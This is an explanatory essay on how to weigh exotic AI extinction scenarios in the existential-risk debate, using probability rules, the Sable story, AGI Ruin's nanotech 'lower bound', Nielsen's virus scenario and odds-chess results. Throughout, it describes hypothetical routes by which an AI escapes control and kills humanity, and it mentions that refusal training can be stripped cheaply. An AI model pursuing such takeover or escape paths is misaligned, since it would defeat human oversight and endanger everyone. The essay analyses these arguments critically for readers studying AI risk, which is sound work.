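# How to judge speculative extinction mechanisms in arguments about existential risk from AI

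## What exotic extinction scenarios are and why they are disputed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. Most writing on it is about whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves. Some writers also describe how such a system might kill everyone. The methods they describe range from engineered disease, which has some precedent, to ones that nobody has seen work.

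An exotic mechanism is a proposed cause of human extinction that has no precedent at scale and depends on unproven technology or on effects that nobody notices in time. In a covert scenario, people do not recognise the cause of their extinction until it is too late to respond. Scenarios are often both exotic and covert, but they can be one without the other. A swarm of machines consuming the landscape would be exotic but easy to see. A pathogen that spread to most of humanity before anyone fell ill would be covert, although pandemics are familiar.

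### The usual examples, and the familiar means

Four examples come up often. One is changing the environment until people cannot live in it. In Aventine's 2021 interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that would turn the oceans to acid while trying to fix the climate. Another is sterilisation through diet or radiation, so that humanity dies out by ageing without anyone being killed. Russell and his interviewer also touch on this as a side effect of the same badly specified goal. A third is induced mass suicide, in which a system persuades or manipulates people into ending their own lives. The last is self-replicating nanomachines, microscopic devices that build copies of themselves from surrounding material.

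Unlike more exotic scenarios, pandemics and nuclear war have a historical record, or at least a body of modelling. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, and that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. For nuclear war, it reports one modelling team's estimate that an exchange between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and a rival team's prediction of much less soot and a milder outcome.

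These figures are terrible, but they fall short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that lays out a plausible path from a natural pandemic to human extinction, and he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Journalists are sometimes less careful. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a September 2026 CNN wire story on Scripps News, describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life, which is a stronger claim than the review supports.

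According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and left any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to do this before people could learn about the threat and respond. These requirements are hard to meet, and they explain the form that exotic scenarios take. Many are covert, presumably because secrecy would keep people from responding in time, and some involve sterilisation because it would prevent survivors from reproducing.

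Unlike the familiar means, which have evidence behind them but would probably not cause extinction, the exotic ones could cause it in theory but have almost no evidence behind them. The closest real parallel to covert sterilisation is hormone-disrupting chemicals, which some researchers have linked to falling fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls it premature to count these as extinction threats. Yet he also judges that technologies not yet developed plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of extinction, so a reader cannot dismiss a mechanism merely because it is strange. His judgement is subjective, though, and he acknowledges that researchers in this field have no comparable extinctions to draw on.

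### From grey goo to 2026

The nanomachine story is older than the current worry about AI. K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, coined the term "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for runaway replicators that consume all living matter. From 2001 to 2003 he argued in print with the chemist Richard Smalley, who held that basic physical principles rule out the molecular assemblers the idea depends on, and in 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term. Grey goo replicators needed only to copy themselves, but writers on AI added an intelligence that plans. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, described a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as a process that "hits small targets in large search spaces", and so might arrive at outcomes that people would not have considered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*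 (2014) contains the best-known covert version. As Shortform's *The 3 Possible Negative Effects of AI In the Future* summarizes it, an AI spreads tiny factories through the atmosphere too thinly to be detected, and they then poison the air all at once. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the argument to general readers. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources.

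In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Press interest in how this could happen then rose sharply. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described two broad paths, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranked five scenarios, from a method we could not imagine to a society that AI helps to break apart. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reported a split among contributors to *MIT Technology Review*, one of whom saw no realistic pathway grounded in present-day capabilities, while another was more cautious about ruling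 it out. Most of this coverage was about germs, bombs and hacking. Exotic mechanisms came up mainly in reply to sceptics who had pointed out how hard the familiar ones would be.

### The two positions

Defenders of these scenarios mostly do not ask anyone to believe a particular story, such as one about poisoned air, but offer it as an example of the kind of option a superintelligent AI would have. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that his worry is an AI that "does not need to take our nukes", because it could start from almost nothing and end up with better technology than ours. On this view, a self-improving system would find strategies beyond human imagination, much as a strong chess player finds moves that a novice does not see coming. It could also kill us without hating us. If running more computers served its goals and it did not care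 about people, Soares expects it to remake the world into something we could not survive. Russell says film-makers ask him how the humans in their script might outwit the superintelligence, and he has to tell them that, by definition, they could not.

Critics reply that nobody can check an argument that needs no details. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He told Scripps News that it will do for a casual conversation, but that laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same article that the predictions are not falsifiable. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) conclude that these futures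 can be neither proven nor disproven, only placed on a scale of plausibility. They also examine how metaphor, analogy and exaggeration supply some of that plausibility. Many critics suspect that much of the scenarios' persuasiveness comes from their vividness, because a reader who can picture the poisoned air comes away thinking it more likely.

Neither side, then, gives much weight to the scenario itself. They disagree about which side must supply a mechanism. Soares thinks the conclusion holds without the scenario, while Xing thinks no conclusion is worth acting on without a scenario that someone could test.

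### The probability needed to judge a scenario

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that it will snow tonight thinks snow is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. What AI researchers call p(doom), their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is a credence. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put his at 10 to 20% and regards all such numbers as gut feeling. He may well be right, since the rules of probability constrain how a person's credences fit together but don't determine which credences to start with.

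Conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true, written P(B | A) and read "B given A". If the morning bus is late on 60% of snowy days and 10% of other days, then P(late | snow) is 0.6.

The rule for "and" multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If the chance of snow is 0.2 and the chance that the bus is late when it snows is 0.6, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Since no probability is greater than 1, adding another condition cannot raise the total. A story with five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, has a probability of about 0.33.

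The rule for "or" adds, and then takes away the overlap so as not to count it twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the chance of snow tonight is 0.2, the chance of a power cut is 0.1 and the chance of both is 0.02, the chance of at least one is 0.28. With many independent possibilities, it is easier to multiply the chances that each one does not happen and subtract the result from 1.

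These two rules clear up some confusions. Walsh orders his five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise, and argues that this is also roughly the order from least to most probable. He can be right only because his scenarios are alternatives to one another, as a virus and a nuclear war are. When one claim includes another, the vaguer claim must be at least as probable. "An AI kills everyone somehow" cannot be less probable than "an AI kills everyone with a virus", because a virus is one of the ways an AI could do it.

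Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a credence. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose your credence in snow is 0.2, so your odds are 1 to 4, and then the bus is late. If a late bus has a probability of 0.6 with snow and 0.1 without, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying your odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a credence of 0.6. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change your credence. This is a problem for any scenario in which everything would look normal, because normal observations are then no evidence for it.

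### Three questions that people run together

Whether an AI would want the outcome depends on its goals. "Want" here covers both a system that steers towards human extinction and one that accepts extinction as a by-product, like Russell's climate machine. Whether an AI could bring the outcome about, by any means at all, depends on its power. Whether this particular mechanism would work is mostly a question for chemists, biologists and engineers.

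When a team from RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out to describe how AI could cause human extinction, it left motive aside. One member explained in Scientific American that "we asked only whether it could succeed in such an attempt". The team also did not count a societal collapse, however bad, as extinction. This strictness should be more common. Axios notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

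Public arguments confuse the question of whether a particular mechanism would work with the question of whether an AI could succeed by any route. Khlaaf addresses the first when she points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Soares addresses the second when he says that the AI he fears would not need our weapons. Both may be correct, since they are answering different questions. Walsh objects to the story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips by pointing to planning permission, lawsuits and protest. His objection is about an AI's power in general, because the same obstacles would hamper nearly any scheme that had to be carried out in the open. Xing addresses a single mechanism when he says that assembling a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one piece out of place ruins the whole.

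Judging an exotic scenario means answering the question about the mechanism and then working out how much that answer affects the question about power. The "or" rule connects the two, because an AI could succeed if even one route were open to it. Suppose someone considers four mechanisms, treats them as independent and gives each a 0.05 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then about 0.19. If a chemist showed that one of the four was impossible, the chance would fall only to about 0.14. If the chemist instead showed that it would certainly work and that an AI could carry it out, the chance would rise to 1, which would settle the question about power.

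Real mechanisms are not independent, however, and this can help the sceptic. Smalley's argument against Drexler was about molecular assemblers in general, so if it was sound, it counted against every scenario that needs one.

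## Working out what job a scenario does in the argument

Before you check whether a mechanism would work, it helps to know why the author brought up the scenario. The reason determines whether the whole argument would fail without that mechanism or the author could just name another one.

### Four jobs and a test

Suppose a friend says your house would be easy to burgle, and adds that a thief could climb in through the bathroom window. The remark about the window may be an illustration, one example of several ways in that she has noticed. If you had boasted that nobody could get in, it may be an existence proof, which proves you wrong by showing that at least one way in exists. If she means that a thief is actually going to use that window, it is a forecast. And if she is urging you to pay for bars on the window, the remark is a premise, meaning a claim that her conclusion depends on. The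 bars would be a waste of money if no thief could reach the window.

The simplest way to tell these jobs apart is to delete the scenario and see whether the author's conclusion, or confidence in it, changes. If your friend forgot about the window but still thought the house was easy to burgle because the locks are old and the street is dark, the window was only an illustration. If she instead dropped her advice about the bars, the window was a premise.

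Deleting a scenario from an argument isn't enough to identify it as an existence proof, because the deletion leaves a gap that any other workable route to extinction would fill. A further test is to replace the scenario with another workable one. If the argument still holds, the scenario was serving as an existence proof. For example, if you boast that nobody could break into your house, an unlocked back door refutes you as well as an unlocked window does, but it gives you no reason to put bars on the window. A reader can identify a forecast by asking whether the author would admit to a mistake if extinction happened some other way.

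The test includes confidence because a scenario can partly support a conclusion. An author who still holds the conclusion after deleting the scenario, but with a credence of 0.5 instead of 0.7, was using the scenario as evidence. You can also run the test on yourself. An author may not need the story about poisoned air, but if forgetting it would lower your own credence in extinction, you were treating it as evidence, and it needs checking as evidence.

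### The Sable story

One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic builds and then fails to control. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction". They concede that each of their choices may seem plausible in isolation, but that a few such choices are enough to make any one path very improbable.

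They have also more or less applied the deletion test to their own argument. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the site, they say that the arguments in Part I of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". They chose Sable's story because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it in the near future for the same reason, not because they are sure events will move that fast. They also sketch other ways the story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for years. In another, no breakthrough ever comes and people gradually hand over the economy.

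Yudkowsky and Soares do claim to predict the outcome. The introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes hard calls from easy calls. Steven Adler's review of the book explains that a hard call is a prediction that small variations in the world could upset, while an easy call is about the endpoint that a system reaches whatever path it takes. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a cup of water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes another of the book's examples, in which nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date and method of our extinction as hard calls. But they write that what happens if someone builds superintelligence soon "can, with enough background knowledge and careful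 reasoning, be an easy call" (quoted in *Book Review*, a review on the forum GreaterWrong).

If superintelligence does resemble the ice cube, Sable's story could be wrong in every detail without weakening the book's conclusion. But the story can't show that the resemblance holds. An endpoint is easy to predict when almost all paths lead to it, and a story follows only one path. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing. A hundred stories would show that there are many ways to reach ruin, but not what share of possible futures end there, because an author could write a hundred stories of ruin whatever that share was.

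So the support has to come from elsewhere. Adler finds three claims beneath the book's conclusion: that a superintelligence built with today's methods would end up with goals we didn't intend, that it could best achieve those goals without us, and that it would be capable enough to kill us. None of these claims mentions Sable. Neither do the objections in Lawfare's review, which calls the thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard it is to give an AI the goals we want, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Removing the story would leave both the claims and the objections unchanged.

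AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the makers of a 40-minute video changed when they retold the book's story. The book's Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks as a single mind across 200,000 chips. The video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a scaled-up version of current systems. The makers wanted to keep the plot simple and to show that disaster might not need a major breakthrough in design. The video's Sable is still dangerous, so the danger didn't depend on the details they changed. But the video also presents the book's main arguments, and its makers kept the assumptions that do matter, such as an AI that is both hostile to our interests and able to act on its own.

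The disclaimer "isn't a prediction" applies to only part of the story, though. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They think the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the physical limits. On the index page for *Part II*, they say they gave the story only one AI as smart as Sable partly because that is realistic. A single story can therefore do several jobs, so the test is best applied to each part separately. Deleting a particular device from the ending would not weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but showing that no AI could get far ahead of human technology would seriously weaken their claim that we would lose to a superintelligence.

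It would also be a mistake to treat the story's plausibility as evidence, because it mostly reflects how Yudkowsky and Soares chose to write the story. They say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, since a faster one would have felt less plausible. They expect the real future to be stranger, and they describe the story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

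Some critics think the argument relies on the story more than its authors admit. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they expected a book with this title to be full of evidence, but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables. Scott Alexander is less concerned. His *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten describes Part II as a science-fiction story with "appropriate caveats" that it is only an example. These readings are compatible, because Sable may be an honest illustration of an argument that is poorly supported. In that case the fault is in Part I, and showing that Sable's plan wouldn't work doesn't address the argument there.

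### The lower bound in AGI Ruin

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In the second item, Yudkowsky makes the general claim that a powerful enough mind with some way to affect the world would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. He then gives what he calls a concrete example, in which an AI with internet access gets microscopic machines built that kill everyone at the same moment.

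Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model". A lower bound is a value that a quantity can't be less than. If you have seen someone lift 100 kilograms, that is a lower bound on what they can lift, even if you don't know their limit. Similarly, if a human can describe a route to extinction that works, a superintelligence has at least that route available, and probably better ones. Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as an existence proof of such a route, not as a prediction that an AI would choose it.

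The scenario's job in the argument affects which objections count. Yudkowsky would agree that a superintelligence would do something cleverer, so that reply doesn't weaken his case. He picked nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis has shown what is physically attainable, and that this is "sufficient to carry the point". A more serious objection is that physics or chemistry rules out the machines. If so, the scenario sets no bound and he needs another example.

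The third item on Yudkowsky's list suggests that he thinks his conclusion would survive without the nanotechnology example. It describes other systems he considers dangerous enough, including one that could manipulate people like machinery and one that could build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. Neither needs nanotechnology. But he doesn't work these out in the same detail, so a reader who deletes the nanotechnology example has much less support for the general claim and should be less confident in it, even if Yudkowsky wouldn't be.

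He does have one good reply to his earlier critics, who used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without enormous computers. He notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. The critics had mistaken a hard problem for a nearly impossible one. AlphaFold 2's success removes an objection to one step and is a reason for caution about similar objections, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps would work.

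The same essay uses another scenario to indicate how powerful a protective AGI would have to be. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds a safe AGI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required. The nanotechnology scenario, by contrast, describes the least that a hostile system could do.

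### A scenario for practising objections

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is more explicit than most authors about what his scenario is for. He wants to explain why well-informed people disagree about artificial superintelligence (ASI), and he imagines a doomsday cult asking an ASI for help with an engineered virus. He says he is using the scenario to show the patterns of argument and counter-argument common in this debate, not to convince anyone.

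Nielsen then answers the objections a sceptic might make. Developers will train the AI to refuse, but other people can remove that training cheaply. Such a virus may be impossible, but each of the required properties already exists in some natural virus. The cult may seem far-fetched, but Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse. The best objection, in Nielsen's view, is that humanity would prevent the attack in other ways, by controlling the equipment, screening orders and using the police and intelligence services, with AI helping the defenders too. He answers that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

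Nielsen is mainly worried about whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity, and about an ASI making it easier to find. The virus is one candidate, and he mentions others briefly to explore the range of possibilities. He says that nobody yet knows of such a recipe. He would still have reason to worry if the virus, or any other single candidate, turned out not to work. If every candidate failed, he would still have his argument from history, that deep knowledge of nature tends to bring dangerous powers along with useful ones, as quantum mechanics did. But he would presumably be less confident, so the candidates together provide some evidence even though he offers each one only as an illustration.

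His list also shows which objections would still apply if the scenario were replaced. Doubts about whether the virus could exist matter only for scenarios that involve a virus. The point about institutions would apply to almost any scenario, which is presumably why he ranks it so highly.

### When a refuted story gives way to another

Arguments about extinction often repeat the same exchange. A critic asks how exactly an AI would kill everyone. The defender offers a story, and the critic finds a step that wouldn't work. The defender says that this misses the point, because an AI would have other options, and offers another story. Khlaaf's and Soares's remarks about nuclear weapons follow half of this pattern.

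Critics understandably find this unfair. Checking a mechanism takes expertise and time, and if defenders can simply replace it, the critic has spent a week refuting something the defenders' argument never depended on. But defenders have a complaint too. They said there were many routes to extinction, someone insisted on an example, and now the critic is treating the example as the whole claim. Yudkowsky and Soares expected this, and say it would be easy to find implausible details in any story they could have told.

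Whether someone can replace a failed scenario with a new one depends on the job the first one was doing in the argument. If it was an illustration, they can switch freely, as long as they have a separate argument for the general claim that critics can attack instead. If it was an existence proof, they can also switch, but until the new scenario has survived some checking, the claim that a route to extinction exists has only the support it had before the first one was offered. If it was a forecast, they can't switch without admitting that the forecast was wrong. If it was a premise, the argument doesn't support its conclusion until they find another premise that does.

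It isn't legitimate to change a scenario's job after it has been refuted. If an author uses a mechanism to prove that extinction is possible, then calls it a mere illustration once a chemist finds the flaw, the author is still relying on the credence that came from the failed proof. Readers can check which job the scenario originally had by looking at how the author introduced it before anyone attacked it.

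If a defender offers five existence proofs and all fail, that is some evidence that workable routes are hard to find, or at least that this defender is bad at finding them. The strength of that evidence depends on why they failed. If all five stories need the same impossible device, they should count as one failure. A replacement counts as a new story only if it avoids the flaw that made the original fail.

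Closing off one route to extinction has some value even when others remain. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that better screening at DNA synthesis laboratories and a major effort on cybersecurity could make the world "a little more secure". They think preventing an outcome like Sable's would take much larger changes. To do more than close one route, a critic needs an objection that applies to many stories, like Walsh's about planning permission and lawsuits.

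Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. A contest between the stories would be unfair to both sides, because a detailed happy story is improbable for the same reason Sable's is. They add that in optimistic stories the AI tends to be unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals we want, or unrealistically powerless. This is a better point because it concerns what optimistic stories have in common, so the two sides can argue about it without choosing a plot.

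### The bind over specifics

A defender who speaks only in general terms sounds empty. Xing complained about this kind of "handwaving", and Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes an AI investor who complained that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". But adding details lets critics refute the story piece by piece, while readers who aren't looking for flaws may find it more convincing than its probability warrants.

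Nielsen thinks this bind comes partly from the subject itself. The most direct way to argue for the danger is to describe a detailed path to extinction, but a better description also gives more help to anyone who wants to carry it out. He therefore sympathises with the investor but calls the vagueness something to "celebrate and preserve". He also points out that if we can describe a path in detail, then by definition finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Writers have a similar difficulty with characters much cleverer than themselves. So any story we can tell will probably leave out whatever a superintelligence would add, although we know some of its limits, such as the laws of physics.

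He thinks another problem with really good arguments is that people act on them. If someone had proved in the early 1940s that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them, and the proof would have prevented the event it described.

Nielsen says that these obstacles would exist whether the fears were well founded or "total baloney". If he is right, you can't infer from a lack of detail that the danger is imaginary. You also can't infer that it is real, because explaining why evidence is missing doesn't provide any. Nielsen thinks that the current arguments on both sides are weak, and he warns that a story can be compelling without being true. He would rather ask first whether a recipe for ruin exists, and then whether an ASI could discover it. The first question is about physics and technology, and people can discuss it without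 agreeing on how clever an AI might be.

### Scenarios that authors keep to themselves

Some people say they know of a route to extinction but won't describe it. This can be responsible, but it leaves everyone else unsure how much weight to give a scenario they can't examine.

A claim that a cheap route to extinction exists is testimony, and readers can weigh it with a likelihood ratio. Suppose your credence that such a route exists is 0.1, and a respected weapons designer tells you that she knows one. If you think there was a 0.5 chance she would say this if the route existed, and a 0.1 chance if it didn't, the ratio is 5 and your credence should rise to about 0.36. If the claim instead comes from an anonymous forum commenter, who had a 0.5 chance of making it if the route existed and a 0.4 chance if it didn't, your credence should rise only to about 0.12. The numbers are invented, but they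 show why the source matters. Independence matters too, because claims from ten commenters who have all read the same forum are much weaker evidence than ten independent claims.

Nielsen tells how Ted Taylor, whom he calls the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design but would not describe it because it was too simple. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own, which supports Taylor's claim. But so far as anyone knows, nobody has built these bombs, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Taylor may have been right about the design while the main obstacle was somewhere else, and a listener who knew only that the secret existed couldn't have found that out. Withholding the details also didn't prevent all the harm, because the hint was enough to set people to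 work.

A withheld scenario can be weak evidence that a route to extinction exists, for people who have reason to trust the source. It can't illustrate anything, because nobody else can see it. It is also a poor premise in a public argument, since critics can't check it and governments can't tell which precautions would help.

Authors have options between publishing a recipe and saying nothing. Nielsen's example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists believe our immune systems would fail to recognise them. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life published an explanation of the dangers in *Science*, so other scientists could examine their reasons. They also publicly gave up the work, which makes their warning stronger evidence than a statement alone, because people don't often abandon their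 own research over a danger they don't believe in. Where even the reasons are too dangerous to publish, an author could show them to a few qualified sceptics, who could then report whether the scenario held up. The public would still be relying on testimony, but it would come from the sceptics rather than from the person who thought of the scenario.

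## Testing the claim that a superior opponent will find a way

The superior-opponent argument holds that we can predict defeat by a much more capable opponent without predicting its moves. Nobody needs to know a route to extinction, on this view, because an opponent much better at planning than we are would find one we can't foresee. This is a bolder reply to sceptics than claiming to know a route but keeping it secret. Defenders who replace a refuted extinction story with a new one are usually relying on this argument. It is also their main reason for thinking that defeat is easy to predict even though the method isn't.

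### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky gave the core of the argument in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). When he plays chess against someone better, he can't predict their moves, but he can predict that they will win. He adds that "the more the player's actual action surprises me, the more confident I become" of the result. He gives another example in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, and you would be just as confident of arriving if the friend lived in another district and took different roads. That confidence depends on knowing that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

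To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs several more claims than these essays supply. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. We can't predict the particular actions of an opponent far better than us at planning.
2. We can still predict that such an opponent will reach its goal, as long as we know the goal, the opponent knows the terrain, and the result depends mainly on planning.
3. A superintelligent AI would be far better than us at the planning that decides who controls the world.
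4. Its goal would be one that it could best reach by killing us, or by using up what we need to live.
5. It would have, or could get, enough resources and access for better planning to prevail.
6. So it would probably kill everyone, and our inability to say how is no reason to doubt this.

The first two premises are general claims about opponents, and they are the most secure. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the first with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by copying its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter-than-human system's actions. Even if his proof is sound, it supports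 only the first premise, because it shows that the system's method is unpredictable but doesn't show who would win.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of each move an opponent will make but still sure of the result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a mind much greater than his own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that this state of mind is coherent. Suppose you give a probability to each legal move that Deep Blue might make next, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue. Your confidence that you will lose to Deep Blue must therefore come from knowing that it is good at choosing moves that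 lead to wins, rather than from your forecasts of its moves.

An odd move by Deep Blue also suggests that it has seen something you missed, whereas an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises* similarly pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random will constantly surprise you and still lose. Strangeness is therefore a bad sign only if you have separate evidence that the opponent is skilled. This matters for exotic mechanisms because we should expect bizarre stories from authors who are making things up, and people sometimes defend such stories as just what we should expect from a superintelligence.

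### The chess forecast in numbers

Chess has a formula for how confident to be. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score rises to about 0.91 with a 400-point rating gap and about 0.99 with an 800-point gap.

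The formula doesn't refer to any move, opening or style of play, so it expresses Vingean uncertainty in numerical form. It also makes predictions that could prove false. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker player should score about one point in a hundred games. If they scored thirty, we would conclude that the ratings were wrong. Yudkowsky similarly treats Kasparov's superiority over an ordinary grandmaster as a testable claim about how their games will end.

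An expected score differs from a probability of winning because it counts a draw as half a win. A player with an expected score of 0.91 might win 91 games in a hundred and lose nine, or win 82 and draw 18. The difference would matter a great deal in a conflict over survival, since a draw would presumably leave us alive.

### What skill can buy against a handicap

A new AI would start with far less than humanity has, so a better comparison than ordinary chess is odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without a piece. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level from an equal start, to play without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Later results appear in the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela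 Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post by Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots.

| Leela plays without | Human side | Time for each human | Result for Leela | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
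| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| a rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| a queen, for the human's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 | 41% |

These results count against the view that an opponent with fewer resources must be safe. In Jerusalem, Leela won most of its slow games against masters who had an extra rook, even though it moved at blitz speed and ran on home computers, with up to 12 games at once. For decades, chess players had thought it obvious that a master with that advantage would beat any computer in a slow game. Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, expected the missing rook to make more difference than it did.

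The results also show the limits of the engine's skill. In the queen-for-knight challenge, titled players played more than 400 games with three minutes each, plus one second per move. Xiong was the only one to finish ahead, so the engine could overcome the handicap against everyone but him. He had played many practice games against other versions of the engine, and he had a losing record on the first day he tried.

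Time to think helped the humans at least as much as extra material. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games. Kaufman concludes that slow play was worth about 600 points to the humans. That may be a little high, because Leela did better against stronger opponents. It performed at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, which puts the gap nearer 500. Either figure is much larger than the difference between knight and rook odds, which is about 200 points. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2600 would score evenly with an extra knight, and one rated about 2400 with an extra rook. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played an eight-game match at knight odds, with an hour each. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes a post that has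 Benjamin leading 4–3 with one game left, so he could do no worse than draw the match.

The humans who won in Jerusalem exchanged pieces until the position was simple enough to play almost perfectly, and all of them scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by another engine. Leela won by keeping the board complicated until its opponent made a mistake. If this carries over to AI, people facing a cleverer opponent should focus more on slowing things down and limiting what it can do than on outwitting it.

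But these exchange rates came from games rather than theory, and they surprised experts. The bots had played over a million games by December 2025, and their operators kept adjusting them during that time. We have no such figures for how much intelligence makes up for having no army, no factories and no legal right to own anything. An AI trying to take over the world also couldn't practice a thousand times against real governments, although it might simulate them.

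### Whether the forecast carries over to the world

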